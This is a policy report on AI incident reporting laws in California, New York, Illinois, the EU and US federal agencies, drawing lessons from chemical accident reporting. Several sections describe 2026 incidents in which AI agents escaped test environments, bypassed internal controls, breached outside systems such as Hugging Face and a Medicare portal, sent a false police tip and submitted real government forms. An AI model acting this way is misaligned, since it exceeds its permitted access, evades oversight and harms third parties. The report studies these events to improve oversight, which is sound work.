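SB 53's whistleblower section defines the same term more widely. There, the theft of a model's weights counts even if it causes only property damage, and the model can be below the computing threshold. But this definition only helps determine which employees the law protects when they raise concerns. Those employees may report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general or a federal authority, and their employer may not retaliate. California may therefore hear about an incident that a developer should have reported but didn't.

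### When the clock starts

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. A company might spend weeks deciding whether an event meets the definition, then argue that it had only just discovered an incident. Illinois gives developers 72 hours from when they learn enough to have a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so a slow internal debate doesn't extend the deadline. New York requires a report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred "or" within 72 hours of having reason to believe it has. The law doesn't specify which deadline applies if the two dates differ, so the regulator should decide this before a dispute arises.

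The 24-hour warning goes to the appropriate authority, such as the police, instead of the office that collects the normal reports. This separates urgent warnings from reports used for other purposes, as American chemical law does. But 24 hours is a long time in an emergency, and chemical companies must give notice of a release immediately.

The normal report is short. The states' forms must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Developers don't have to give the cause, the safeguards that failed or the changes they made afterwards, all of which could help another company avoid the same failure. If they learn more later, they may amend the report but don't have to. So little detail is reasonable in an initial report due within 72 hours, but none of the laws requires a fuller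 one later. New York could require one without new legislation, because its office may issue rules on "post-critical safety incident information".

### What happens to a report?

The state office must review every report from a developer and may review reports from the public. In California and Illinois, the office or the attorney general may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. New York's office may share them with other government bodies. The laws do not provide for sending reports to other developers, the companies most likely to repeat the mistake.

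The public will see only the yearly summaries, which must be anonymised and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, security or public safety. There are so few frontier developers that a detailed description of an incident might identify the company, so officials may publish very little. Chemical companies' accident histories, by contrast, were available to anyone who requested them. SB 53's stated reason for secrecy is that reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold a description of an unrepaired weakness, but a weaker reason to withhold the date and the developer's name after the repair.

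New York and Illinois will require large frontier developers to file a statement identifying their owners, offices and contacts, and each state will publish a list of the companies that have filed. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. SB 53 doesn't require such a filing. The lists will show which large companies accept that they fall under the law, including those that never have an incident, but not how many models each company runs or how much people use them. Without that exposure data, nobody will be able to calculate an incident rate.

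Large developers must also send each state a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries cover possible harms, so they don't replace a count of actual incidents.

From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. As the act is worded, the auditor checks compliance with the section on safety frameworks and transparency, but the duty to report incidents is in a different section. The auditor might still look at incident records, because a developer's framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. But the act doesn't expressly require the auditor to look for unreported ones.

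*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) also defend California's approach, which lets companies design their own safety practices while officials check the results. They add that the state must still make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

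### The European Union's two duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places one reporting duty on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" and another on providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers. A model counts as posing systemic risk by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

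| | General-purpose models with systemic risk | High-risk AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Serious incident" | "Serious incident" |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | 15 days; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread breach of rights or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Recipient | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | National market surveillance authority |
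| Confidentiality | Officials must protect confidential information | Officials must protect confidential information |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Member states set the penalties |
| Start | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 | Postponed to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |

Only the dates for high-risk systems have moved. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and the member states agreed on the new dates in May 2026. The delay covers the classification of systems as high-risk, so the reporting duty has no systems to apply to until the classification rules take effect.

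The act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to a person's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. It doesn't require 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so a single death to which a chatbot contributed could qualify, although the provider might dispute that its model was a cause.

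"Without undue delay" is vague, so the Commission's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models sets deadlines. Companies that sign it, including OpenAI, promise a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, with a limit of 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach. They also promise updates while the incident continues and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Chemical regulators found that a company can't explain an accident in the first few hours, and a series of reports fits that experience better than the single short report that the American states require.

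### Testing the laws on the Hugging Face breach

During an internal OpenAI test of its models' cybersecurity skills in July 2026, the models got out of the test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and informed the EU's AI Office (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*).

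California's law was already in force, but officials said that the event did not meet its reporting threshold, according to GovAI. No injury was reported, which rules out the triggers for stolen weights and loss of control, and the damage was far below the level of a catastrophe. The deception trigger comes closest, because OpenAI said that its agents had bypassed internal controls. But bypassing a control is not the same as deceiving the people who run it, and the deception would also have had to materially increase catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so an identical event in January 2027 would probably not be reportable there either.

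Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, considers this gap a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The governor had vetoed Wiener's earlier, broader bill before signing SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, asked the state in August to strengthen it. OpenAI had little to lose by then, because its own incident was already public and a stricter law would also bind its competitors.

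The European law was stronger in this case. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the AI Act required the breach to be reported, but that it may not require this for future incidents. The act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, so a developer could argue that the act does not cover an escape during the testing of an unreleased model. This is a serious weakness because developers test models for dangerous abilities before releasing them.

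Even when a company notifies the AI Office, the public and other developers may learn little. GovAI points out that the EU requires neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of lessons with the industry. The Hugging Face breach led to limited, voluntary investigations, which produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered. In the chemical industry, the CSB can investigate a serious accident without the company's invitation.

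### How other incidents came to light

The breach was one of several in 2026. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and that Anthropic disclosed the incidents itself. Three other cases each affected a government body.

| Event | When it happened | When the authority learned of it |
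|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal | June | September |
| An Anthropic model sent a false tip to Philadelphia police | July | Early October |
| An Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete visa applications | May and August | Anthropic reported it and disclosed it publicly in October |

Australia's prime minister said the Medicare breach had minor direct effects but was "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). By November his government was planning stricter AI rules.

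*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how the visa case began with a routine test, in which the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. The department processed none of the applications and said its systems had not been compromised. A chemical regulator would probably class this as a near miss. The model acted outside the test, but the applications did little harm, partly because they were incomplete.

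In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic detected the false tip in late September, more than two months after its model had sent it, and told the police in early October. A 72-hour deadline that starts when a developer learns of an incident might have led it to tell the police a few days sooner, but only better monitoring could have prevented the longer delay before detection. A regulator should therefore ask for the dates when the incident happened, when the developer detected it, and when it told the people affected. The American reports must include only the first of these.

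None of these events appears to have injured anyone or caused close to $1 billion in damage, so none would clearly have required a report under the three state laws. Even if the companies and the people affected had kept quiet, no state office would have been entitled to a report.

### The federal position

Merken and Scarcella list the main federal rules that apply to AI companies because they apply to companies in general. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Anthropic, which filed in October to sell shares to the public, would come under that rule after listing. All 50 states also require companies to notify people whose personal data is exposed in a breach. But a developer that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell anyone if the behaviour exposes no data, hurts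 no consumers and doesn't affect investors.

The White House took a harder line after Anthropic's disclosures. Its new Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to repair any harm, according to Hoefer. The task force then put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. The demand carries political weight, especially with companies that want government contracts, but it is not a law with a defined trigger and penalty.

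The day after Michael's appointment, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency issued voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of advanced AI agents. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the controls its operator set to limit the task or preserve human oversight. The definition includes events that affect nobody outside the company, but excludes those caused mainly by an attacker tricking the agent, for example by planting instructions in a web page it reads.

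The practices also cover a "control near-miss", an event that fell short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. They set up channels where companies can report both kinds of event to the three agencies. They also ask companies to preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, look for root causes and strengthen controls before restarting a system.

Hoefer observes that the visa applications look like a control incident by this definition, and the Hugging Face breach does too. The voluntary federal practices therefore cover the events that alarmed people in 2026, which the compulsory state laws leave out. Companies face no penalty for ignoring the practices, so the agencies' records will depend on which companies choose to cooperate, and a rise in reports could simply mean that another company had joined.

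Congress has several proposals but has passed none. One bill would require companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill", as Merken and Scarcella report. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three broader proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones:

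- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions.

The SAFE AI Act would change reporting the most in practice, because an evaluator inside a company could hear about an incident that managers had decided not to report. But most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

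None of the three broader proposals would override stronger state laws, so developers could face overlapping duties. From January 2027, a single incident could already require reports to five offices: one each in California, New York and the EU, and two in Illinois. Chemical companies complained about similar overlap, and the CSB responded by accepting the number of a report already filed with the federal hotline.

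The state laws contain a similar remedy, which allows a state to let developers comply with a federal reporting rule instead if that rule is at least as strict. New York would still require a copy of each report. California's law doesn't, so its office could fail to learn of incidents that developers report only to the federal government. Adding New York's requirement to California's law would create almost no extra work for developers.

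### How many reports have the authorities received?

No authority appears to have published how many incident reports it has received. California has a confidential online portal for developers and the public, but Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the official page that links to it, gives no figures. The state's first yearly summary isn't due until 2027.

That summary may contain very few incidents, or none. Because the threshold for reporting is so high, a count of zero could mean that nothing serious enough happened, that developers read "loss of control" narrowly, or that they failed to notice an incident. When the CSB's reporting rule was new, the board's list of earlier chemical releases suggested that many companies were not reporting. California has no such list for AI, but it could start one with the incidents that companies disclosed voluntarily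 in 2026.

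## What should trigger an AI incident report, and what should it contain?

The state laws would have missed most of the AI incidents that became public in 2026, and chemical accident reporting suggests how to write better laws. The chemical record is direct evidence of how companies respond to vague triggers and untested forms. Applying those lessons to AI is an inference, because no government has collected AI incident reports for long enough to study the results.

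### Seven choices in any reporting system

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) lists seven choices that the designer of a reporting system has to make. The last column of the table shows how the RMP rule fits this scheme.

| Dimension | Options | RMP rule |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or accountability for harm | Mainly learning, though the EPA also enforces the rule |
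| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, outsiders, companies, employees, governments | Companies report to the EPA |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or compulsory | Compulsory |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Open |
| What happens afterwards | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Mainly public disclosure, within limits |

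A *hazard* here is a flaw in a system, and a *situation* is a setting that exposes the flaw, such as one where an unreliable agent has access to a company's email.

Wei and Heim then compared American reporting systems in nine industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. The list does not include chemical plants, so these cases are a partly independent check on the lessons from the RMP.

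Few of the systems studied serve both learning and accountability, because people who fear a fine are less likely to volunteer a mistake. Mandatory reporting usually covers severe harm and voluntary channels collect the rest, but neither is enough alone. By one estimate, manufacturers filing under mandatory rules send 90 percent of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's main database. Only 23 of some 800 American railroads joined a voluntary scheme for reporting close calls.

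The cases also support collecting reports from several kinds of people. In the longer 2025 version of the paper, Wei and Heim cite a study that estimated that 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the aviation regulator's database. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of the reports and added details to another 7 percent. Knowledge of an AI incident may be similarly spread among several parties. The developer has the model's logs, the business that used the model knows what task it set, and the owner of a damaged system knows what broke. A shared incident number, like the one that links CSB reports to hotline calls, would let a regulator combine their accounts.

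Wei and Heim did not weigh the costs of reporting against its benefits, so their cases can help readers choose between designs but don't prove that any design is worth the expense.

### What should a register list?

The RMP register lists each company's plants, the processes at each plant, and the chemicals in each process. An AI register could similarly list each developer's models by version, the settings in which each version runs (public products, business customers, internal use and testing), and what the model can access in each setting, such as the open internet or a payment system. A regulator could then count these entries as it would count plants.

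Developers should add a model to their filing before they first use it internally, just as a chemical company must update its filing before a new listed substance exceeds the threshold quantity. Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* that developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had advanced skills relevant to cyberattacks, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it.

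An AI register could also avoid a gap in the RMP rule. EPA's *Accidental releases from non-covered processes* explains that a company doesn't have to report a release from a process that holds less than the threshold quantity of a chemical, even if the release injures someone. A registered AI developer should report incidents with any of its models, because a small model that can make payments may do more harm than a large one that can only answer questions.

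Developers should also have to explain why a model leaves the register. In May 2004, the EPA began asking chemical plants why they were leaving its register. Of the 1,387 plants that gave a reason, 803 had stopped using listed chemicals or cut their stocks below the threshold. But 1,165 plants from the first wave, nearly 8 percent, had neither filed again nor formally left by the end of 2005. An AI developer should state whether it withdrew a model, replaced it or believes the law no longer applies.

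### Triggers that people can count

A trigger is countable if two people reading the same records would agree on whether an event qualifies. When a trigger isn't countable, companies set their own limits, as they did for "significant" damage under the RMP rule.

Carmakers have exploited similar vagueness. According to Wei and Heim, the American road safety regulator did not make clear which documents about defects manufacturers had to hand over. Some manufacturers denied that the defects existed or affected safety, and one later voluntarily recalled vehicles for the same problem.

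Precise wording can leave loopholes too. Some states exempted encrypted data from their laws on reporting data breaches, so companies did not report thefts in which the hackers had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent in states that closed the loophole.

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) instead bases reporting on a "national security case" that a developer would write before releasing a model. The developer would then report any event that weakened a claim in that case. This could catch a kind of failure that nobody had thought to list. But a developer that made few claims would have little to report, so comparing incident counts between developers would mean little. This rule would work better as an extra duty than as the main trigger.

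Wei and Heim say it is still unclear whether triggers for AI incident reports should depend on outcomes, on a system's behaviour or on broken procedures. The scheme proposed below combines outcomes and behaviour. It is based on evidence from chemical accidents, and no regulator has tested it.

| Tier | Event | What the developer files |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incident | A death or hospital admission that a log or complaint links to the system | A short report within 72 hours and a full one later |
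| Serious incident | At least $1 million in loss or damage | The same |
| Serious incident | An agent gets past an access control, such as a login, without the system owner's permission | The same |
| Serious incident | During a test or internal task, an agent acts on an outside system that is not on the task's approved list | The same |
| Serious incident | Someone steals a model's weights | The same |
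| Near miss | One of these events would have happened if a person, a safeguard or luck had not prevented it | Counts every three months, with full reports on some events |
| Hazard | A flaw that has not yet caused an event | A voluntary report |

The approved list applies only to tests and internal tasks, because agents in public use visit millions of websites that nobody could list in advance. The $1 million figure comes from the CSB's rule, but here it should rise with inflation.

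The two agent triggers require no injury and no minimum loss. Together they would cover the Hugging Face breach, the Medicare breach and the visa applications. The trigger for deaths is harder to apply, because people may disagree about whether a chatbot contributed to a suicide. The law should require only modest evidence of a link and accept some doubtful reports, as the CSB does.

### How much should developers report about near misses?

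Near misses can greatly outnumber accidents. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1 percent of reported incidents caused major harm, 18 percent caused minor or temporary harm, and 82 percent caused no harm. Another estimate is up to 300 near misses for every harmful event.

Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, would require reports of near misses but not of hazards, because they fear hazard reports could flood the system. Their example of a near miss is a self-driving car that fails to stop at a stop sign when no other car is at the junction. GovAI also wants near-miss reports to be compulsory, but near-miss systems in the nine industries tend to be voluntary.

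At a ratio of 300 near misses to each serious incident, a hundred serious incidents would come with 30,000 near misses, far more than a new state office could read. Developers could therefore send counts of near misses every three months, drawn from automatic logs where possible, and write full reports only on those where luck or the last remaining safeguard prevented harm. The form should record which of the two it was, because if luck prevented the harm, the safeguards failed or did not exist.

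Regulators should not rank developers by how many near misses they record, because a developer that improved its monitoring would probably record more even if its models behaved better.

### Training, testing and internal use

GovAI recommends that reporting laws cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It describes agents that tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and agents that hacked into at least one major technology company.

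Chemical regulators' reporting rules also cover accidents outside normal production. A rule limited to normal production would have excluded the Texas City explosion, which happened during a restart.

The best objection is that developers run some tests to provoke bad behaviour, and might run fewer of them if they had to report every failed test. The law can avoid discouraging these tests by basing the duty to report on where the effects occurred. A developer would not have to report a model that tried and failed to break out in a test designed to see whether it would, but would have to report one that reached someone else's computer, whatever the purpose of the test.

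### Comparing two forms

CSET published Dixon and Frase's list of components in January 2025 as a template for mandatory reports. The list draws on existing AI incident databases and on reporting in transport, healthcare and cybersecurity. The table compares the list with the RMP accident record, which the EPA's *Five-Year Accident History* describes.

| Subject | RMP accident record | Dixon and Frase |
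|---|---|---|
| Type of event | Accidents with listed consequences | Incident or near miss |
| Time and place | Date, time and duration; location is in the plant's registration | Start and end dates, location and sector |
| What was involved | Chemical, quantity and source, such as a valve | Documents on the system, the model and its training data |
| Harm | Numbers of deaths, injuries and evacuations; cost of damage | Seven types of harm, plus severity factors such as duration and whether anyone can put it right |
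| Cause | An initiating event and up to eleven contributing factors | Technical factors and other factors, such as misuse or weak governance |
| Existing safeguards | In a separate section of the filing | In the incident report |
| Response | A checklist of changes, including "none" | A description of the response and an ethical impact assessment |
| Exposure | Number of employees, stocks of chemicals, and filings from plants without accidents | None |

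Dixon and Frase's list includes "exposed population size", but they define it as the number of people harmed. In a chemical filing, the exposed population would include everyone a release could have reached. Their "frequency" is the rate at which affected people experience harm, so it also leaves out uses of the system that went well. A regulator with a complete set of these reports would still be unable to calculate an accident rate.

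Their form covers safeguards better than the RMP record, which includes what a company changed after an accident but not which safeguard should have prevented it. Other companies need that information to check their own safeguards.

The RMP record is better at measuring harm, because two companies can usually agree on how many people went to hospital but may disagree on how severe or reversible a harm was. Dixon and Frase leave the design of a severity scale to later work. Until someone has tested such a scale, the form should record harm as numbers of people, sums of money and hours of disruption.

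A combined form could be shorter than theirs. The documents on a model and its training data belong in the register, where a developer would file them once and update them with each version. The incident report would then need only the version number in place of those documents. The ethical impact assessment could wait for a full investigation.

GovAI's recommendations suggest two more items. One is a way to trace an action to a particular agent, since the victim of a breach may not know whose agent was responsible. The other is a statement of which data the developer has preserved. Without this requirement, a developer could lose evidence by deleting its logs on schedule.

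The form should also accept "unknown" as an answer. The EPA lets companies mark the weather or the initiating event as unknown, which shows that they considered the question, whereas a blank could mean that they forgot it.

### Trying the form out first

The EPA learned about many of the faults in its form only after more than 15,000 plants had used it, and clarifying the instructions did not reduce the share of reports that didn't qualify. A regulator should therefore test its questions before requiring anyone to answer them.

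Epidemiologists have a standard way to develop a questionnaire. They begin with open-ended interviews or small group discussions to learn what people understand by a term. For example, researchers who ask about "access to medical care" may mean a family doctor when patients are thinking of pharmacists or massage therapists. After drafting the questions, the researchers watch a few people fill in the form, ask them what was unclear, and check some answers against other records. They then revise the form and repeat the process until the answers are satisfactory.

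For AI, a regulator could write 20 short descriptions of events and ask incident staff at several developers which ones they would report. If half would report an agent that ignored one order to stop and half would not, the definition of "loss of control" needs more work. Besides lawyers, the test should include engineers and customer support staff, who are more likely to see an incident first. It would take a few weeks and cost far less than repairing several years of inconsistent data.

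### Which denominator?

Exposure data for AI could count users, tasks or hours of work. The number of users is easy to understand, but one user may ask a question a month while another runs a hundred agents. The number of tasks is closer to the actual activity, but one task may last seconds and another days. An *agent-hour*, which is one hour of work by one agent, accounts for long tasks but treats summarising documents the same as moving money. A narrower measure counts only agent-hours with access to outside systems, which requires good records of each agent's permissions.

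Chemical filings have a similar problem, because the number of employees at a plant doesn't show how many of them an accident could endanger. If a plant's 90 employees all work the same shift, an explosion could endanger all of them. If they work three shifts of 30, it could endanger about 30.

The choice can reverse a comparison between companies. Suppose that developer A mainly runs a chatbot, developer B mainly runs agents for businesses, and every incident involves an agent entering someone else's computer system without permission.

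| Measure | Developer A | Developer B | Which looks worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 20 | 60 | B, by 3 times |
| Per million users | 0.2 (100 million users) | 6 (10 million users) | B, by 30 times |
| Per billion tasks | 10 (2 billion tasks) | 60 (1 billion tasks) | B, by 6 times |
| Per million agent-hours | 2 (10 million hours) | 2 (30 million hours) | Neither |
| Per million agent-hours with outside access | 20 (1 million hours) | 3 (20 million hours) | A, by nearly 7 times |

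The last row is the fairest for this kind of incident, because an agent without outside access has little opportunity to cause one. For chatbots that encourage suicidal thoughts, the number of users or conversations would be a better denominator. Developers should therefore file several measures, and the regulator should choose the one that fits the incident.

Hours spent in testing need to be listed separately. A model in a sealed test environment officially has no outside access, so a breach like the one at Hugging Face would otherwise add an incident to the count without adding any hours of exposure.

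Even the best denominator doesn't make the comparison entirely fair, since A's agents may do harder work. Usage figures will also leave out most use of open models. They may be commercially sensitive, but the regulator could keep the exact numbers confidential and publish ranges.

### What does a report of zero incidents mean?

AI developers should file reports regularly even if they have had no incidents, as chemical plants must under the federal rule on the *Five-Year Accident History*. If the risk summaries that large developers must already submit to the states also included incident counts and exposure data, a regulator could distinguish a developer that had no incidents from one that had not looked for any.

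A count of zero means much more after a million tasks than after a hundred. Suppose that a developer runs *n* independent tasks and that each has the same probability *p* of an incident. The chance of having no incidents at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95 percent confidence, set that chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

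The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 10,000 tasks without an incident, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If users then gave the released model 100 million similar tasks, that rate would produce 30,000 incidents.

The rule also works for periods of time. A chemical plant that has had no accidents in five years could still have a rate of up to 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6 accidents a year. That is 24 times the RMP average of one in 40 years.

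The tasks must be independent, but in testing they often aren't. If a developer runs 100 scenarios 100 times each, it gets 10,000 results, but if the model tends to behave the same way each time it is given a scenario, the developer learns little more than it would from 100 tasks. The upper limit would then be closer to 3 in 100. A filing should therefore state how many different scenarios the developer tested and how many times it ran each one.

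### How far does the comparison with chemical plants hold?

AI has no agreed threshold quantity. American and European laws set different thresholds for training computation, and neither measures danger directly. But chemical thresholds are imperfect too, and regulators still use them. The EPA's list, for example, still omits the fertiliser that exploded in West, Texas. A regulator could also use several tests at once, such as training computation, number of users and access to outside systems, and register any developer that meets one of them. If it sets the thresholds too low, some companies will have to fill in a form unnecessarily, which is a small burden. These tests would only determine whom to register. To compare developers fairly, researchers would still need an accepted way to score how hazardous a model is, like the total hazard measure for chemical plants.

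Copies of one model can also fail together. An explosion at one chemical plant rarely causes another elsewhere, but a faulty update could make thousands of copies of a model misbehave on the same day. Treating these as thousands of independent failures would exaggerate how much anyone had learned and make statistical estimates look more precise than they are. A good form can handle much of this by recording the model version and any common cause, so that analysts can count the underlying failures separately from the number of people harmed. Shared flaws can also be easier to fix, because a developer that hosts its own model can repair every copy at once, while a lesson from one chemical plant has to reach thousands of others separately.

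Model versions change within months, whereas the RMP studies compared five-year periods, so a developer might replace a version before a regulator had enough data on it. Filing every three months would help, but rare accidents might still be too few to count. A better option is to follow a safeguard across several versions, much as analysts follow a plant that replaces its pumps. Much of what surrounds a model changes more slowly than the model itself, and successive versions may run in the same test environment, with the same monitoring software and permission rules.

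The small number of developers is the hardest problem. *Drivers of accident preparedness and safety* could draw on accident histories from about 15,000 plants. Suppose there are only six frontier AI developers, and three have had a serious incident. A researcher looks for features that exactly three of the six share, such as a particular kind of audit. Even if a feature has no connection to safety, there is a 1 in 10 chance that the three developers with it are exactly the three that had incidents or exactly the three that didn't. If the researcher tries ten such features, at least one will probably look like a perfect predictor by luck.

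Six companies are too small a sample for reliable statistical comparison, but researchers could instead compare sessions of agent use, with the case-control design that Rosenthal and colleagues proposed for chemical plants. For example, they could match 100 sessions in which an agent exceeded its permissions with 100 similar sessions in which it didn't, then compare the tools, instructions and monitoring. This could show which working conditions are risky, but not whether a developer's debts or management culture make accidents more likely, which the RMP studies tried to find out for chemical companies. To learn that, regulators would have to rely mainly on detailed investigations.

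### A sample record

The record below applies the proposed form to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI would have to fill in the blank entries. The missing exposure entry, the number of similar tests run, matters as much as the missing cause, because one escape in ten such tests would be far more worrying than one in ten thousand.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Incident number | |
| Developer | OpenAI |
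| Models and versions | |
| Setting | Internal test of cybersecurity skills |
| Outside systems on the approved list | |
| Date of the event | July 2026 (day blank) |
| Date of detection | |
| Trigger | During a test, models acted on an outside system |
| What happened | The models got out of the test environment and compromised part of another company's infrastructure |
| Affected organisation | Hugging Face |
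| Date the developer told the affected organisation | |
| Deaths and injuries | None reported |
| Cost of damage | |
| Hours of disruption | |
| Safeguards in place | A separate test environment and internal controls, which OpenAI said its agents had bypassed |
| Initiating event | |
| Contributing factors | Inadequate safeguards for the test; others blank |
| What stopped the event | |
| Authorities informed | EU AI Office (date blank) |
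| Logs and other data preserved | |
| Changes made afterwards | |
| Other events with the same cause | |
| Exposure: agent-hours in similar tests that quarter | |
| Exposure: number of different test scenarios | |

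## How can a regulator get honest AI reports and learn from them?

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026). At first the attack appeared to be the work of one or two agents. In late August METR, a research institute that evaluates AI models, published an outside review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The review put the number at about 700, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). If OpenAI had filled in the sample record in July and nobody had updated it, the record would still describe a much smaller attack.

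A regulator therefore needs a process that begins with a short notice and continues until the developer has fixed the fault. The table gives one possible version, with a lesson from chemical accidents for each step.

| Step | What happens | Chemical experience |
|---|---|---|
| First notice, within 72 hours | The developer states what it knows about the event and who is affected | A company can file the CSB's first report in about 15 minutes |
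| Preserved records, at once | The developer stops deleting relevant logs | Some companies skipped investigations because the accident had destroyed the equipment |
| Verification, in the first weeks | The regulator checks serious or surprising entries | A few phone calls would have removed 56 false deaths from the RMP filings |
| Full report, within 60 days of resolving the incident | The developer explains the causes and the safeguards that failed | Six months gave chemical companies time to find causes, but some filed years late |
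| Investigation, for the gravest events | Outsiders examine records and question staff | At Texas City, investigators found eight earlier releases from the same stack |
| Correction, at any time | The developer adds dated changes | Managers struggled to remove false alarms from emergency records |
| Lessons, as soon as they are useful | The regulator warns other companies and checks the repair | Chevron left a known pipe problem unrepaired before its 2012 fire |

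### The first notice and the full report

By 21 July OpenAI could name the affected company and the models behind the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. That would have been enough for a first notice, even though the scale and causes took weeks to establish.

The EU's code of practice already has companies report incidents in stages. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, companies that sign the code must update the authorities every four weeks until they resolve an incident. Their reports must cover the chain of events, the root cause and the corrective actions, and the companies must keep the documents for at least five years.

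A first notice can have a short deadline without forcing developers to guess at causes, as long as it requires only what they already know. Companies' worry about short deadlines is reasonable for reports that require more. In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, warned in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* that such deadlines lead to premature and unreliable reports.

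Waiting for a complete account also has drawbacks. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), after OpenAI discovered that its agent had breached the Australian Medicare portal, it took a month to tell the government and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation. Governments could give developers a staffed emergency contact so that reports don't go to a general inbox.

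Early notices will contain mistakes, so developers need an easy way to correct them. OpenAI updated its public account of the Hugging Face breach several times, for example to add that there had been limited use of four accounts on outside services. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such changes are a failure only if a company makes them silently. If each correction has a date, investigators can see what the company knew at each stage.

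### GovAI's seven recommendations

In its September 2026 brief, GovAI recommends that policymakers:

1. make near-miss reports compulsory;
2. cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable ways to trace an action to a particular agent;
5. specify which data developers must preserve;
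6. pilot safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports; and
7. require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and ensure that the lessons reach the rest of the industry.

The recommendations on near misses and internal use cover which events developers must report. The others cover what happens next, and they depend on one another. An investigator can do little without logs, and nobody can ask for the right logs without knowing whose agent was involved.

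### Keeping the evidence

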